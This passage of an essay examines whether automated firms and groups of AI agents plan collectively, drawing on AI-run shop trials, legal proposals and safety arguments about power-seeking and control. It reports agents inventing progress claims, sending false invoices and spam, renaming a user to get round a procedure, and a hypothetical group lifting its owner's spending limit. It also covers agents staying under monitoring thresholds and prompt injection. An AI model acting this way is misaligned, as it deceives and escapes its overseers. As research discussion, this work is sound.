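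This is clearly planning, and most of it happens in one place, though the copies could plan as well. Patel briefly mentions a different design, in which departments that do well receive more money and computing power. That design would rely on selection, as in the garden-pump trade. He thinks that in either design the firm would still need profits and losses to judge whether its internal plans were any good.

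In *From AGI to ASI*, a report written mostly at Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) suggest that fully automated corporations could be group agents in List and Pettit's sense, with beliefs and goals distinct from those of their members. They discuss such firms as one way to get from AI about as intelligent as a typical person to AI that outperforms large organisations of experts. The firm might coordinate through markets, or an AI chief executive might direct it centrally. Because the executive could in effect talk to every employee, the firm would need fewer layers of management.

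The report assumes that the members of these firms are as capable as people, so it is about what planners might become together. It also suggests that roles in today's groups of agents are often superficial, because the same general model plays each role with a different prompt, and that the groups often gain more from working in parallel than from dividing up skills. The four programs that bought garden pumps are much more specialised. The demand forecaster could not do the order sender's job, whatever its prompt.

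### Project Vend

The best-documented trial is Project Vend, run by the AI company Anthropic with Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents in real businesses. In its first phase, in 2025, a single agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes some of the agent's instructions, which described it as the owner of a vending machine, told it to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

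The agent, called Claudius, did badly. Employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a large loss, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Its funds fell from $1,000 to a little under $800 in about a month.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which Claudius ran on newer models, with better tools and revised instructions, alongside two other AI agents. Seymour Cash, the chief executive, set targets and decided on financial requests. Clothius designed and ordered custom merchandise such as T-shirts and stress balls. The business opened a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare.

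The managing agent probably deserves little of the credit. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which gave up an item's whole price, while discounts gave up only part. Anthropic concludes that the shop may have become profitable despite the agent's management.

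Cash was not a careful planner either. In one message, it reported revenue of $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000 and gave the gap as $12,287.25 instead of $12,350.80. On some nights, the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" for hours.

Fixed procedures helped more. When a customer asked for a new product, Claudius had to look up the price and delivery time before answering. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic. The inventory system also began to show what each item had cost, which made it harder to sell at a loss by accident. Anthropic compares such procedures to institutional memory, which is similar to Nelson and Winter's claim that firms store knowledge in their routines.

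Clothius was more successful than Cash, perhaps because it had a clearly separate job. Cash was supposed to correct Claudius's mistakes, but it ran on the same model and had many of the same weaknesses.

The trial does not show how much organising the agents as a team contributed overall, because Anthropic changed the models, tools, instructions and roles over the same months, and its employees grew tired of pressing Claudius for discounts. A fair test would be to run the newer model alone, with the same tools and procedures, and compare its results with the team's.

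People also still did some of the thinking. Claudius could not pay for anything without checking with a human. When an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, Cash welcomed the idea and drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. It dropped the plan only after another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures.

### A shop, a café and several startups

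In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop selling books, candles and snacks. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave $100,000 and a credit card to Luna, an agent based on Claude. Luna chose the stock and hired staff. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that the shop was down $62,000 after about four months.

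Luna had trouble sticking to its own decisions. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, describes a worker who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but then forgot it. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) adds that the lab eventually prompted Luna to search its memory for policies and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, which human staff reviewed and carried out.

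In Bratman's terms, Luna had adopted a plan that did not constrain its later choices. A simple program that counted late arrivals and reported the fifth to the manager would have followed the policy better. Luna also approved every request for time off, including some that forced the shop to close because it had no staff. One employee, Kaia Rivera, told the New York Times, "I have to boss the boss more than in a normal situation."

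Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona, based on Google's Gemini, gave instructions to human baristas. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports sales of $5,700 in about a month, while Mona spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. Some of that spending may have been the usual cost of opening a café, but Mona bought 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins, and canned tomatoes that weren't used in any dish on the menu. It ordered too much bread on some days and ordered too late on others, when the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

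A member of Andon Labs' staff blamed Mona's limited context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. When old orders dropped out of it, Mona no longer took them into account. The pump wholesaler's programs are far less capable but would not make this mistake, because the scaffold enters the current stock in the table every night. However, they could not have obtained a permit for outdoor seating, as Mona did.

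*A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes HurumoAI, which is closer to a whole company. The journalist, Evan Ratliff, shared the job of chief executive with an agent called Kyle, and other agents ran technology, sales and personnel. The company produced an app that has some users, but it has made no money.

Communication inside HurumoAI was poor. When Ratliff joked about a company outing, the agents exchanged more than 150 messages about venues and dates in two hours and used up $30 of credit. The technology chief reported a 40% improvement in the app's mobile performance, although no one had worked on it. When an agent made up a claim like this, the claim stayed in its memory and the agent later treated it as true. A planner that works from false records can choose sensibly and still get bad results, so the firm first needed someone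 to check what its agents wrote down, which Ratliff did himself.

In other trials, a single agent ran a business. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* gave an agent a working iPhone app, a computer, $350 and instructions to grow the business as much as possible. After 24 hours, the app had grown from 61 users to 66, the agent had spent $99.50, and there was no new revenue.

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a larger trial, in which seven models each received $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. None earned anything. Providers blocked Qwen 3.8 for sending too many emails, so it switched to billing strangers for work it had not done. The organisers immediately voided the trial's false invoices, which totalled $12,431. Grok 4.5 collected the addresses of about 780 job seekers and sent them spam. Muse was inactive for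 more than 40 hours in a row.

Three days is a short time to find customers, and a new human business might also have earned nothing. Simulations allow longer trials. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test in which a single agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year and has to deal with dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could earn about $63,000, and Epoch AI says that even top models earn only a small fraction of this.

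### Organisations compared with single agents

These businesses do not show whether a firm with several agents does better than one agent working alone, since they differ in models, budgets and tasks. TheAgentCompany, a test published in 2024 by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere, does not show this either, because it scores the work of only one agent. It simulates a software firm with its own chat, files and code, where language models play the agent's colleagues, and sets 175 tasks in areas such as programming, finance and personnel. In the 2025 edition, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed about 30% of the tasks. Models have improved a great deal since, so this figure is a poor guide to current agents.

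One agent in that test could not find the right colleague on the company's chat system, so it renamed another user to match the person it was looking for. An agent can therefore satisfy the wording of a procedure while defeating its purpose.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) compares a group of agents with a single agent. A lead agent based on Claude Opus 4 divided a research question among helpers based on the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, which searched at the same time. On Anthropic's own set of research questions, the group did 90.2% better than Claude Opus 4 working alone.

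Some of this gain probably came from extra computing. Anthropic reports that a single agent typically uses about four times as much text as an ordinary chat and a group about 15 times as much, so a group uses nearly four times as much as one agent. In another information-search test, the amount of text used explained 80% of the variation in results. Research also divides easily into separate searches. Running a shop is more like the sequential planning tasks on which groups did worse than single agents, because today's order depends on what the shop bought last week.

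AI agents may also behave differently in groups than alone. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) compared organisations of agents with single agents on 12 tasks, some for a simulated consultancy and some for a software team. The organisations' solutions served the business goals better but were less aligned, even though their models were aligned when working alone.

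One possible reason is that dividing the work can hide its purpose from the agents doing it. Suppose the pump wholesaler asks one agent to reduce the number of returned pumps. It might suggest a longer returns form and ask a second agent to write one. The second agent receives only a request for a thorough form, and a third, which measures the results, is told only that returns have fallen. A single agent doing all three jobs could more easily notice that the firm was making refunds hard to get. This explanation is speculative, and a single agent might notice the problem and go ahead anyway.

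### Where the plan was held

Judging whether one of these businesses planned as a collective requires knowing which part predicted the results of different options and chose between them.

| Business | Where most of the planning took place | What else shaped its decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, phase one | One Claude agent | An instruction to make a profit |
| Project Vend, phase two | Claudius, Cash and Clothius | Procedures, stock records and human checks on purchases |
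| Andon Market | Luna | Reminders from employees and the lab |
| Stockholm café | Mona | An instruction to run a profitable, friendly café |
| HurumoAI | Ratliff and several agents | Records that contained invented facts |
| Bottleneck Labs' trials | One frontier model in each business | A short instruction |

Fortune (2026) reports that each of Andon Labs' businesses has a lead agent that acts as chief executive and sub-agents that handle buying, customers and logistics. Each business is therefore an organisation, but its lead agent still makes the larger decisions. Without Luna, its lead agent, Andon Market would keep its sub-agents but lose the part that decides what kind of shop it is.

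The second phase of Project Vend is the best case for planning by an organisation. When Claudius quoted a price, the procedure made it look up the cost, the inventory system supplied some of the facts, and Cash's targets influenced what counted as a good result. Simon would have said that the decision had premises from several sources. But Claudius could have combined these premises by itself, and it had tried to in the first phase.

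Every business in the table relied on parts that can plan, so none of them tests whether a firm made only of parts that cannot plan could itself plan. Their poor results do not count against that possibility, since many of the failures came from general-purpose agents that forgot things, were too accommodating to customers or made up facts. A demand forecaster does none of these things, although its forecasts can be wrong.

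The closest commercial example may be automated buying at large retailers. Bloomberg reported in 2018 that Amazon had moved much of the forecasting, ordering and pricing in its retail business from employees to algorithms, under a programme called "Hands off the Wheel". These systems are closer to the pump wholesaler's programs than Luna is. But people chose the systems' objectives, supervised them and ran the rest of the company, so the systems automated one department at most.

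To test this properly, researchers would connect narrow programs that cannot plan alone, let them run a small business, and then introduce an unfamiliar change, such as a ban on their best-selling product. If the business adapted sensibly before losing much money, and nobody had written a rule for that event, researchers could attribute the response to the organisation as a whole.

### Companies that nobody owns

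An automated corporation also needs a legal form. At Andon Market, the workers' legal employer is Andon Labs, not Luna, and Andon Labs guarantees their pay. Delaware, where many US companies are registered, requires a corporation's directors to be human.

The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that software could get around such rules by controlling a limited liability company (LLC), a flexible kind of business whose members can write most of its rules themselves. His method has four steps:

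1. A person sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC does whatever a certain program decides.
3. She transfers money or other property to the LLC.
4. She leaves, and the LLC continues without any members.

The program would control a legal person that could own property, sign contracts and go to court, though the program would not be a legal person itself. If this worked for the wholesaler, its four programs could keep buying pumps for a company with no owner, as long as some customers still wanted the pumps.

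The last step is the most doubtful. The model law Bayern relied on dissolves an LLC that has had no members for 90 consecutive days. He argued that the operating agreement could override this rule. Matthew Scherer objected in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that legislators never meant to create companies without people, and that courts would be unlikely to read the law that way. Bayern also suggested having two LLCs own each other, so that each would have a member even with no humans left. A court might reject this for the same reason.

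Lynn LoPucki saw more danger in the possibility. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), he argued that companies controlled by software would do best in crime, because punishment deters them less than it deters people. They could also hide that software controlled them, since governments often do not know who controls the companies they register. Banning them in one place would achieve little if they could re-register elsewhere, and states that compete for registration fees have a reason to accept them.

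LoPucki's warning depends on how capable the software is. The agents that sent false invoices in 2026 did not profit from doing so, and their organisers could shut them down. But his point about registration applies even to simple programs, because a company can keep its owner's name secret whatever software runs it.

### The Algorithmic Corporation

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose the Algorithmic Corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans would own and AIs would control. They want to solve the problem of identifying AI agents. If dozens of agents from several developers cause harm together, and half of them no longer exist, a court may be unable to tell which agent caused it or even how many there were.

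An A-corp could own property, make contracts and be sued. Every official action would need a digital certificate that identifies the company. The human owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could pass limited powers on to other AIs. For instance, the wholesaler's manager might let the order sender spend up to €15,000 but not borrow.

This would make it much easier to trace an action to a human owner. Arbel and colleagues also make a more ambitious claim, that A-corps would in time become coherent agents with stable goals. In outline, they argue as follows:

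1. AIs need money, energy and computing power to achieve their goals, and they would hold these through A-corps.
2. The managers of an A-corp therefore have reason to protect its resources and to share control only with AIs that have the same goals.
3. Managers that choose badly will waste the company's resources, and such companies will eventually fail.
4. The surviving A-corps will mostly pursue coherent goals, and will obey the law when breaking it would cost them too much.

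An AI with long-term goals would plausibly need resources, since it cannot run without computing power, but the order sender needs only enough for tonight's run. Current agents also do not reliably protect the resources they have. Luna approved every absence at a shop that was losing money, and Muse spent more than half of its 72 hours asleep. More capable agents may be more careful, but the argument depends on managers that plan ahead.

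The managers must also be able to recognise which AIs share their goals. In Project Vend, sharing a goal did not make Cash a good supervisor of Claudius. Both had the job of making the shop profitable, and both ran on the same model, yet Cash approved most of the generous deals it was supposed to prevent. A human employee also persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that many colleagues had voted on a name for the new chief executive, and Claudius eventually announced that a staff member called Mihir had been elected to the job. A certificate would have stopped Mihir from signing contracts, but not someone like him from persuading the agent that holds it.

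Even managers that share every goal can produce inconsistent decisions if they vote separately on connected questions, as in the discursive dilemma. The A-corp therefore needs both good managers and a good procedure for combining their judgments.

Selection requires no foresight, so it is the only part of the argument that could work for a firm made of narrow programs. But it removes firms that run out of money, which are not always the ones with incoherent goals. A firm with incoherent goals can survive because it has a valuable patent or because its owner keeps funding it. Andon Labs, for example, plans to run its shop for the full three years of the lease whether or not it makes a profit.

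Selection also favours whatever the market rewards, so if courts catch only a few of the A-corps that cheat their customers, some of the best survivors may be good at cheating. A surviving firm may also be only an as-if agent, like the pump wholesalers with fixed orders. Patel expects selection to work faster on AI firms than on human ones, because a successful AI firm could copy itself exactly. Copying would spread good organisation quickly but reduce the variety that selection depends on.

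Whether an A-corp obeys the law depends on how much it can lose. Suppose the wholesaler could save €9,000 a year by no longer testing its pumps, with a 5% chance that an untested pump injures someone and a court awards €400,000. The expected cost is €20,000, so a manager that plans will pay for the tests. But if the A-corp owns only €100,000, it can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is €5,000 and skipping the tests is profitable. Requiring A-corps to carry insurance could restore the incentive to test, if insurers charged more to firms that skipped the tests.

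The original four programs would not respond in either case. Their table has no column for damages, so a lawsuit would not change what they do until somebody added that column or the money ran out.

Arbel and colleagues expect an A-corp's goals to match those of its top managers, and lower-level AIs to have less influence. If they are right, an A-corp will be coherent mainly because a coherent planner runs it. The planner's goals may still differ from the owners'. Patel sees a similar problem between AI executives who know everything about a firm and shareholders who know almost nothing.

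### Could the firm itself be responsible?

Arbel and colleagues make a practical case for A-corps. They want penalties that change what AIs do, and they do not claim that the AIs deserve them. Christian List asks the moral question in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). He points out that corporations and AI systems can both pursue goals and cause serious harm, and that sometimes no individual human is fully to blame. If nobody else can be responsible either, there is a gap in responsibility.

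In *Group Agency*, List and Pettit proposed three conditions under which an agent is fit to be held responsible. The agent must face a choice between options that differ morally, be able to judge those options, and have enough control to choose between them. None of these requires a human body, so List thinks some AI systems might meet them, as he believes some corporations already do. He also tentatively allows that such systems could have limited rights and legal personhood.

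The wholesaler's programs fail the second condition. They may control a morally important choice, such as whether the firm buys a safe pump or a dangerous one, but they rank orders by profit and cannot judge that injuring a customer would be wrong. Planning is therefore not enough for responsibility. Giving the programs a company, a bank account and an insurance policy would not enable them to make such moral judgments.

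Governments fine corporations, even though people have long objected that blame and punishment make little sense for something that cannot feel guilt or go to prison. The same objection applies to autonomous systems, but List's practical recommendation avoids much of this dispute. He would allow such systems in high-stakes settings only if their makers had built them to act as moral agents, or if some person or company had agreed in advance to take on the liability. Only the second option is available for a firm run by programs like the wholesaler's.

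## Whether groups of narrow systems carry the risks of a planning agent

Liability can make someone pay for a dangerous pump, but it would do little against the danger that AI safety researchers most often associate with planning agents. They worry that a capable system with the wrong objective would seek power, because power is useful for almost any objective, and that people could permanently lose control to it. A firm made of narrow programs might pose the same danger if it can plan. Yet some researchers want to build AI out of many limited systems because they think this would be safer.

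### Drexler's case for services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that AI could come to do almost any task at a superhuman level without anyone building a single superhuman agent. Instead, separate AI services would each have a bounded task. A customer might use one to translate a contract and another to design a bridge, while others developed new services.

Many people in AI safety assumed that such a collection would still act as one agent that maximises a utility function. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern shows that an agent whose choices meet certain rationality conditions maximises the expected value of some utility function. Drexler replies that a system can meet these conditions trivially, for example by never acting or by acting only once, since it then makes no two choices that could conflict.

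Drexler also argues that a service can know a great deal without pursuing anything beyond its task. Knowing more about the world improves a translation program's work but gives it no reason to acquire more computers. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If that is right, a highly intelligent system can have a goal that is complete once it delivers a translation.

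Combining services does not automatically give them a shared objective. There is no standard way to add up the utilities of several agents, and a group of rational members can lack consistent preferences, as results on aggregate demand show for consumers. Clients may want services to work against each other, as when one proposes a bridge design and another looks for faults in it. A client can also consult an agent's competitor, which would make no sense if the two were one entity. Fixed functions cannot collude, because they cannot negotiate or adapt to another agent's purpose.

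These arguments show that a system of services need not be a single agent, but they don't rule out its becoming one, as Drexler accepts. He regards unintended agent-like behaviour as a real concern because people could combine services into a general agent, and because evolution produced powerful agents from simpler cognitive systems. He expected researchers to see many bad interactions between services along the way, and to learn from them, instead of suddenly facing a powerful agent.

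His examples of predictive services include one that predicts the outcome of an action and one that predicts whether people would approve of an outcome. These do the same jobs as the predictor and the scorer in the Tower of Hanoi example. The group would need only a lister and a search loop to plan, although every service in it would still be a fixed function.

### Pressure towards a single agent

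Richard Ngo was broadly sympathetic to the idea that AI services would replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built one system that could do them all. But in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he argued that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

Ngo gives his own essay as an example of a task that is hard to divide. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind as he wrote, and the impression kept changing. It is unclear how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote about them. A machine might learn a good way to divide such work, but people might not understand the divisions. Ngo also points out that calling each lobe of the human brain a service would not make the brain any safer.

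He also expected companies to merge services, because many tasks need the same abilities. If one AI system gave strategic advice that a chief executive could not improve on, and another carried it out just as well, the company would have no reason to keep her. The narrow systems might then become one system with a goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous. Carlsmith also thinks that firms may automate more completely as people become the slowest part of the process. Drexler, however, argued that competition gives firms little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI.

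Even if the services stay separate, something has to choose between them when a new task comes in. Ngo worried about an overseer that would do this for large projects. It would need broad knowledge of the world and would have to follow plans over long periods, so it would be a planner that could use all the other services. Drexler could reply that the overseer might consist of bounded services too. Ngo thinks the two would then disagree mainly about whether an overseer built this way could compete. The AI-run businesses of 2025 and 2026 mostly relied on a lead agent that could plan.

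Carlsmith notes that even if specialised systems each have little need to plan, they might act as one general agent when well coordinated. He allows that such behaviour could arise from interactions between modules that nobody anticipated, but he puts more weight on the simpler possibility that people will build planners because planners are useful.

Drexler returned to the subject in 2023, when large language models were already in wide use. He still held that a system of services is not equivalent to one agent, and still saw no good reason to prefer powerful single agents to organised groups of task-focused ones. He had expected specialised services to come from specialised systems, but language models could translate, write code and answer medical questions with one general technology. He conceded that this weakened his argument that general agents would be too complex. He also found it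 worrying that models able to imitate many kinds of people could readily play the part of a dangerous agent. He now thought people would probably build general agents, even though services had made them less valuable.

Ngo's expectation that general systems would absorb narrow ones has therefore held up fairly well, at least for language tasks. In many of today's groups of agents, the same model fills every role.

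### What a group needs in order to seek power

Carlsmith's argument about power concerns planners with what he calls strategic awareness, which means that their models represent reasonably accurately the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the world. AlphaGo plans but lacks strategic awareness, because its model covers only the Go board. Carlsmith argues that a capable planner with strategic awareness will generally have a reason to seek power if it pursues an objective its designers did not intend. Power here means whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives, such as money, computing resources or staying switched on.

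This argument applies to a group only if the group has an objective and a model that covers its own power, and uses both to select its actions. No individual part has to seek power. Suppose the pump wholesaler's owner is short of cash and enters a limit of 200 pumps per order in a settings file. The scaffold drops any larger order from the table. The best remaining order is 200 pumps, which would give the firm 300 to sell in June and scores €9,000. An order for 400 would score €15,000, but the programs do not change the limit because no row in the table involves changing it.

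To make the software more flexible, a programmer then lets the scaffold add rows for changes to the settings file, and she adds a program that predicts what each change would do. One new row is "raise the limit to 400, then order 400". It scores €15,000, so the ranking program, doing only its usual arithmetic, puts it at the top, and the group removes a restriction that its owner had imposed. A password on the file would stop this, unless the table also had rows for ways of getting passwords.

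A group can lack any one of the three requirements and still do great harm:

| What the group lacks | Example | What makes the harm easier or harder to stop |
|---|---|---|
| A shared objective | Fishing companies that each plan sensibly and together empty a sea | None of them wants the fish to disappear, but each loses money if it alone stops fishing |
| A model of its own power | A grid controller that cuts off one of two towns during certain storms | The operators can switch it off without a struggle |
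| Selection by model and objective | A chemical plant whose software predicts a leak while the valves follow a fixed timetable | Anyone who reads the forecast can close the valves |

The grid controller is Carlsmith's example of a system that pursues the wrong objective without seeking power. He compares the harm from such a system to nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to spread. He finds it much harder to see how people would fail to contain this harm before it threatened humanity's whole future.

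Some groups might resist control without having a model of it. Suppose many firms run ordering software and replace it whenever that is easy. After ten years, most of the software still in use will be hard to replace, perhaps because no other program can read its files. None of it predicts what would happen if someone switched it off. Drexler calls tendencies like this tropisms, a word biologists use for movements such as a plant's growth towards light, and distinguishes systems that have them from agents with a will. Such software might survive a new method of removing it without anticipating that method, as some bacteria survive a new antibiotic.

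### Dangerous abilities and dangerous goals

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, divide the risks of what they call emergent agency into dangerous capabilities and dangerous goals. In their example, a termite colony can build a mound even though a single termite may be unable to, so the colony has a capability that its members lack. On the view they borrow from Dennett, whether the colony also has the goal of building a mound depends on whether assuming that goal helps to predict its behavior.

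A group of narrow systems can have dangerous capabilities without having a goal of its own. Hammond and colleagues give the example of three systems, one that plans research, one that predicts the properties of molecules and one that makes chemicals, which together might be able to design dangerous compounds. A malicious person could provide the goal. Someone could also divide a cyberattack among several models that had each passed their safety tests. Developers mostly test models in isolation, which would miss both dangers.

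As an example of a dangerous goal, they imagine a group of moderation programs on a social network. Each program only increases the time people spend on the site or removes posts that users dislike, but together the programs gradually change users' political views. It is not clear that this change would be a goal. One test would be to see what the programs did if users' views began to shift back. If the programs changed what they showed people until the original change resumed, the group would be adapting as an agent does. If not, the political change would be a side effect, though perhaps a serious one.

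Hammond and colleagues also suggest that agents that come to rely on one another might acquire a collective goal of self-preservation. They say that discussing such possibilities is necessarily quite speculative, and in 2025 they knew of no examples of collective agency among advanced AI agents. METR has since reported that about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, but that collective was made up of capable planners, not narrow systems.

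### Patchwork AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a single system that can do any task people routinely do. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose that AGI may first appear as a patchwork of agents, none of which is general. To write a financial report, for example, one agent might find company filings, another extract the figures, a third analyse the trends, and a fourth assign the work and write the summary.

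They expect such networks to grow because specialised agents can be cheaper than one very capable model, and because shared communication standards make it easier for agents to find and hire one another. The network might even hire people for narrow tasks while it set the objectives itself. General ability could emerge slowly, or suddenly if someone introduced a better program for distributing work. Either way, people might not notice at first. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for several signs:

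- The network routinely solves tasks that no member can solve alone, across a wide range of subjects.
- The most capable coalitions of agents complete increasingly complex tasks.
- New collaborations produce new kinds of ability at a growing rate.
- Some agents settle into stable groups that exchange a lot of information, which might act as "intelligence cores".
- The network suddenly becomes better at solving problems while also accumulating resources and coordinating more closely.

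Most of these are signs of ability, and a large university might show the first four without being dangerous. The last sign is more relevant to power-seeking, but successful businesses also accumulate resources. To find out whether the network had an objective, an observer would need something like the causal tests for agency. For instance, the observer might change how useful a resource was and see whether the network still tried to get it.

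Monitoring would be difficult. Agents can copy themselves, create helpers or disappear, so a group's membership may change while its behaviour continues. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that capable agents may learn to stay just below any fixed threshold that triggers an investigation, so they suggest keeping some triggers secret.

Their case rests partly on the limits of single agents, which have changed quickly. They wrote that most models could handle software tasks of less than three hours, but frontier models have since far exceeded that limit. The more a single agent can do, the less likely it is that general ability will appear first in a patchwork of systems. Their argument about cost is stronger, since a firm may still prefer a cheap forecaster to a frontier model that could do the same job.

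Tomašev and colleagues also see a safety advantage in the patchwork, because overseers may find it easier to regulate messages and payments between agents than to understand the processes inside one large model. For example, overseers could stop agents that run code from directly contacting agents that hold data, or pause trading when activity rises sharply.

### Harm that needs no single agent

Some researchers think that looking for a dangerous agent can distract from dangerous processes. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), Andrew Critch imagines companies adopting software that at first recommends business decisions and later makes them. Companies that keep people in charge fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, until they form a "production web" that can run without human workers or customers. The web keeps expanding production and eventually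 uses up or destroys things that people need and machines do not, such as drinking water and breathable air.

The software in this story can plan, but the web as a whole does not need an objective or a leader. Critch says the web is driven by a robust agent-agnostic process, which leads to much the same result whichever agents take part. If one wholesaler slowed down so that a person could check every order, faster wholesalers would take its customers. So replacing any one company's software with a safer version might change very little.

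Carlsmith disagrees with Critch about where researchers should focus. He would feel substantially better if people could reliably make individual AI systems do what their designers intended. Owners of such systems could ask them for warnings about the water supply and for help negotiating limits. Agreement is possible despite competition. In 1987, for example, governments agreed to cut production of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, even though the manufacturers were competing.

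But information and good intentions are not always enough. Fishing companies may know exactly how fast the fish are disappearing and still fail to agree on quotas. Hammond and colleagues, who are closer to Critch on this point, argue that even capable AI agents that faithfully serve people with very similar aims can produce disastrous results together, so researchers also need to work on cooperation.

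*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes a slower process in which AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government. Institutions serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did the work, institutions would have less reason to respond to what people want. The argument draws on the experience of states that live on oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens' taxes. People's loss of influence in one area could also speed up losses in others, for instance if automated firms used their profits to lobby for laws that suited them.

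On this account, it hardly matters whether AI systems plan. If a narrow program that processes invoices replaces a clerk as completely as a planning agent would, it weakens her bargaining position just as much.

One reply is that people would still own the companies and vote in elections, and could use AI advisers to protect their interests. This might work if people acted early. But property and votes protect people only as long as courts and governments enforce their rights, and those institutions would be under the same pressures. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to expect such pressures, but do not show how strong they would be or whether societies would fail to respond. The danger also depends on how much AI can do. If narrow programs failed whenever circumstances changed, people would keep many jobs and much of the bargaining power that goes with them.

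### Why corporations have not taken over

Katja Grace makes a different objection in *Counterarguments to the Basic AI X-Risk Case* (2022). She takes the usual argument that AI agents would cause a catastrophe and replaces the AI agents with corporations. Corporations pursue goals, they can do things that no individual can, and their goals do not match what is good for humanity. If the argument were sound as it stands, we should expect corporations to destroy the world too. They do cause serious problems, but people do not generally see them as a threat to humanity's existence.

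Grace considers the possible replies that corporations consist of people, who can restrain them, and that corporations may not be intelligent or coherent enough to be so dangerous. But she points out that anyone who gives these replies must add the missing conditions to the original argument and show that AI systems meet them.

Carlsmith notes that human corporations outperform individuals at some tasks, especially those that many people can work on at once. But human abilities limit these corporations, and human values guide them, in ways that would not apply to a corporation without people. For example, an employee can refuse to hide a test result or can tell a newspaper about it. Patel imagines that automated firms might also work much faster than human ones and copy their best staff.

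These replies work better for firms of capable AI agents than for firms of narrow programs. Automating the pump wholesaler would remove the technician who might object to selling a dangerous pump. It would also remove the people who can plan around an unfamiliar obstacle, such as an investigation or a new law. A narrow automated firm could therefore be less restrained than a human corporation but also less able to take power.

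Grace's comparison is less reassuring about slow, collective harm. Companies sold leaded petrol for decades after doctors warned about it in the 1920s. This damaged millions of people's health without any company seeking control over humanity.

### Building with deliberately limited agents

If danger comes from systems that combine too many abilities, designers could try to keep those abilities apart. In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues propose building AI from agents that are deliberately limited in what they know, what they can do and what resources they can use. For example, no single agent in an office assistant would have permission to do all three of the following: read private data, read untrusted web pages and send messages to outsiders. A malicious web page could trick an agent with all three permissions into sending the private data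 to a stranger.

Designers would need to choose the right limits. Hyland and colleagues compare a chess program that looks up positions in a stored table with one that searches through possible moves. Extra storage helps the table program, but extra computing time helps only the search program, so a time limit would not weaken the table program. Researchers do not yet have a good general account of which limits remove which abilities, and most existing methods of shrinking models are designed to preserve their abilities.

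The proposal is expected to let people test each agent against a narrow description of its job, read the messages between agents, and replace a faulty agent without rebuilding the whole system. These benefits are plausible, but the proposal is an argument for a research programme, not a report on a tested system. Hyland and colleagues accept that such systems would have less general capability for the same computing power. Ngo's dilemma remains, because firms that ignored the limits might do better in the market.

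They also recognise that the coordinating agent could become as powerful as the single system they want to avoid. They suggest giving coordinators narrow instructions, having several of them check one another, and referring important decisions to people. But using narrow coordinators would not by itself prevent a group from planning, as the Tower of Hanoi scaffold shows.

The Hanoi group was harmless because its model covered only disks and pegs, and the group could only move disks. So the most important limits are on what the whole group can predict and do. To check these limits, a designer would have to examine the connections between the parts as well as the parts themselves. A guarantee that a group is not an agent would also help, but Proposition 16 gives one only for some groups whose parts never adapt.

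Hyland and colleagues propose controls on connections. They would separate planning from execution and proposals from approval, so that one agent could suggest an action but another agent or a person would have to authorise it. The wholesaler's owner could do the same without changing any of the four programs, by removing the rows about the settings file and requiring her own approval before the scaffold added any new kind of action to the table. The group could then no longer raise its own spending limit. But if the water company banned garden watering, the group could not cancel the pumps on order until she approved a row for cancellations.
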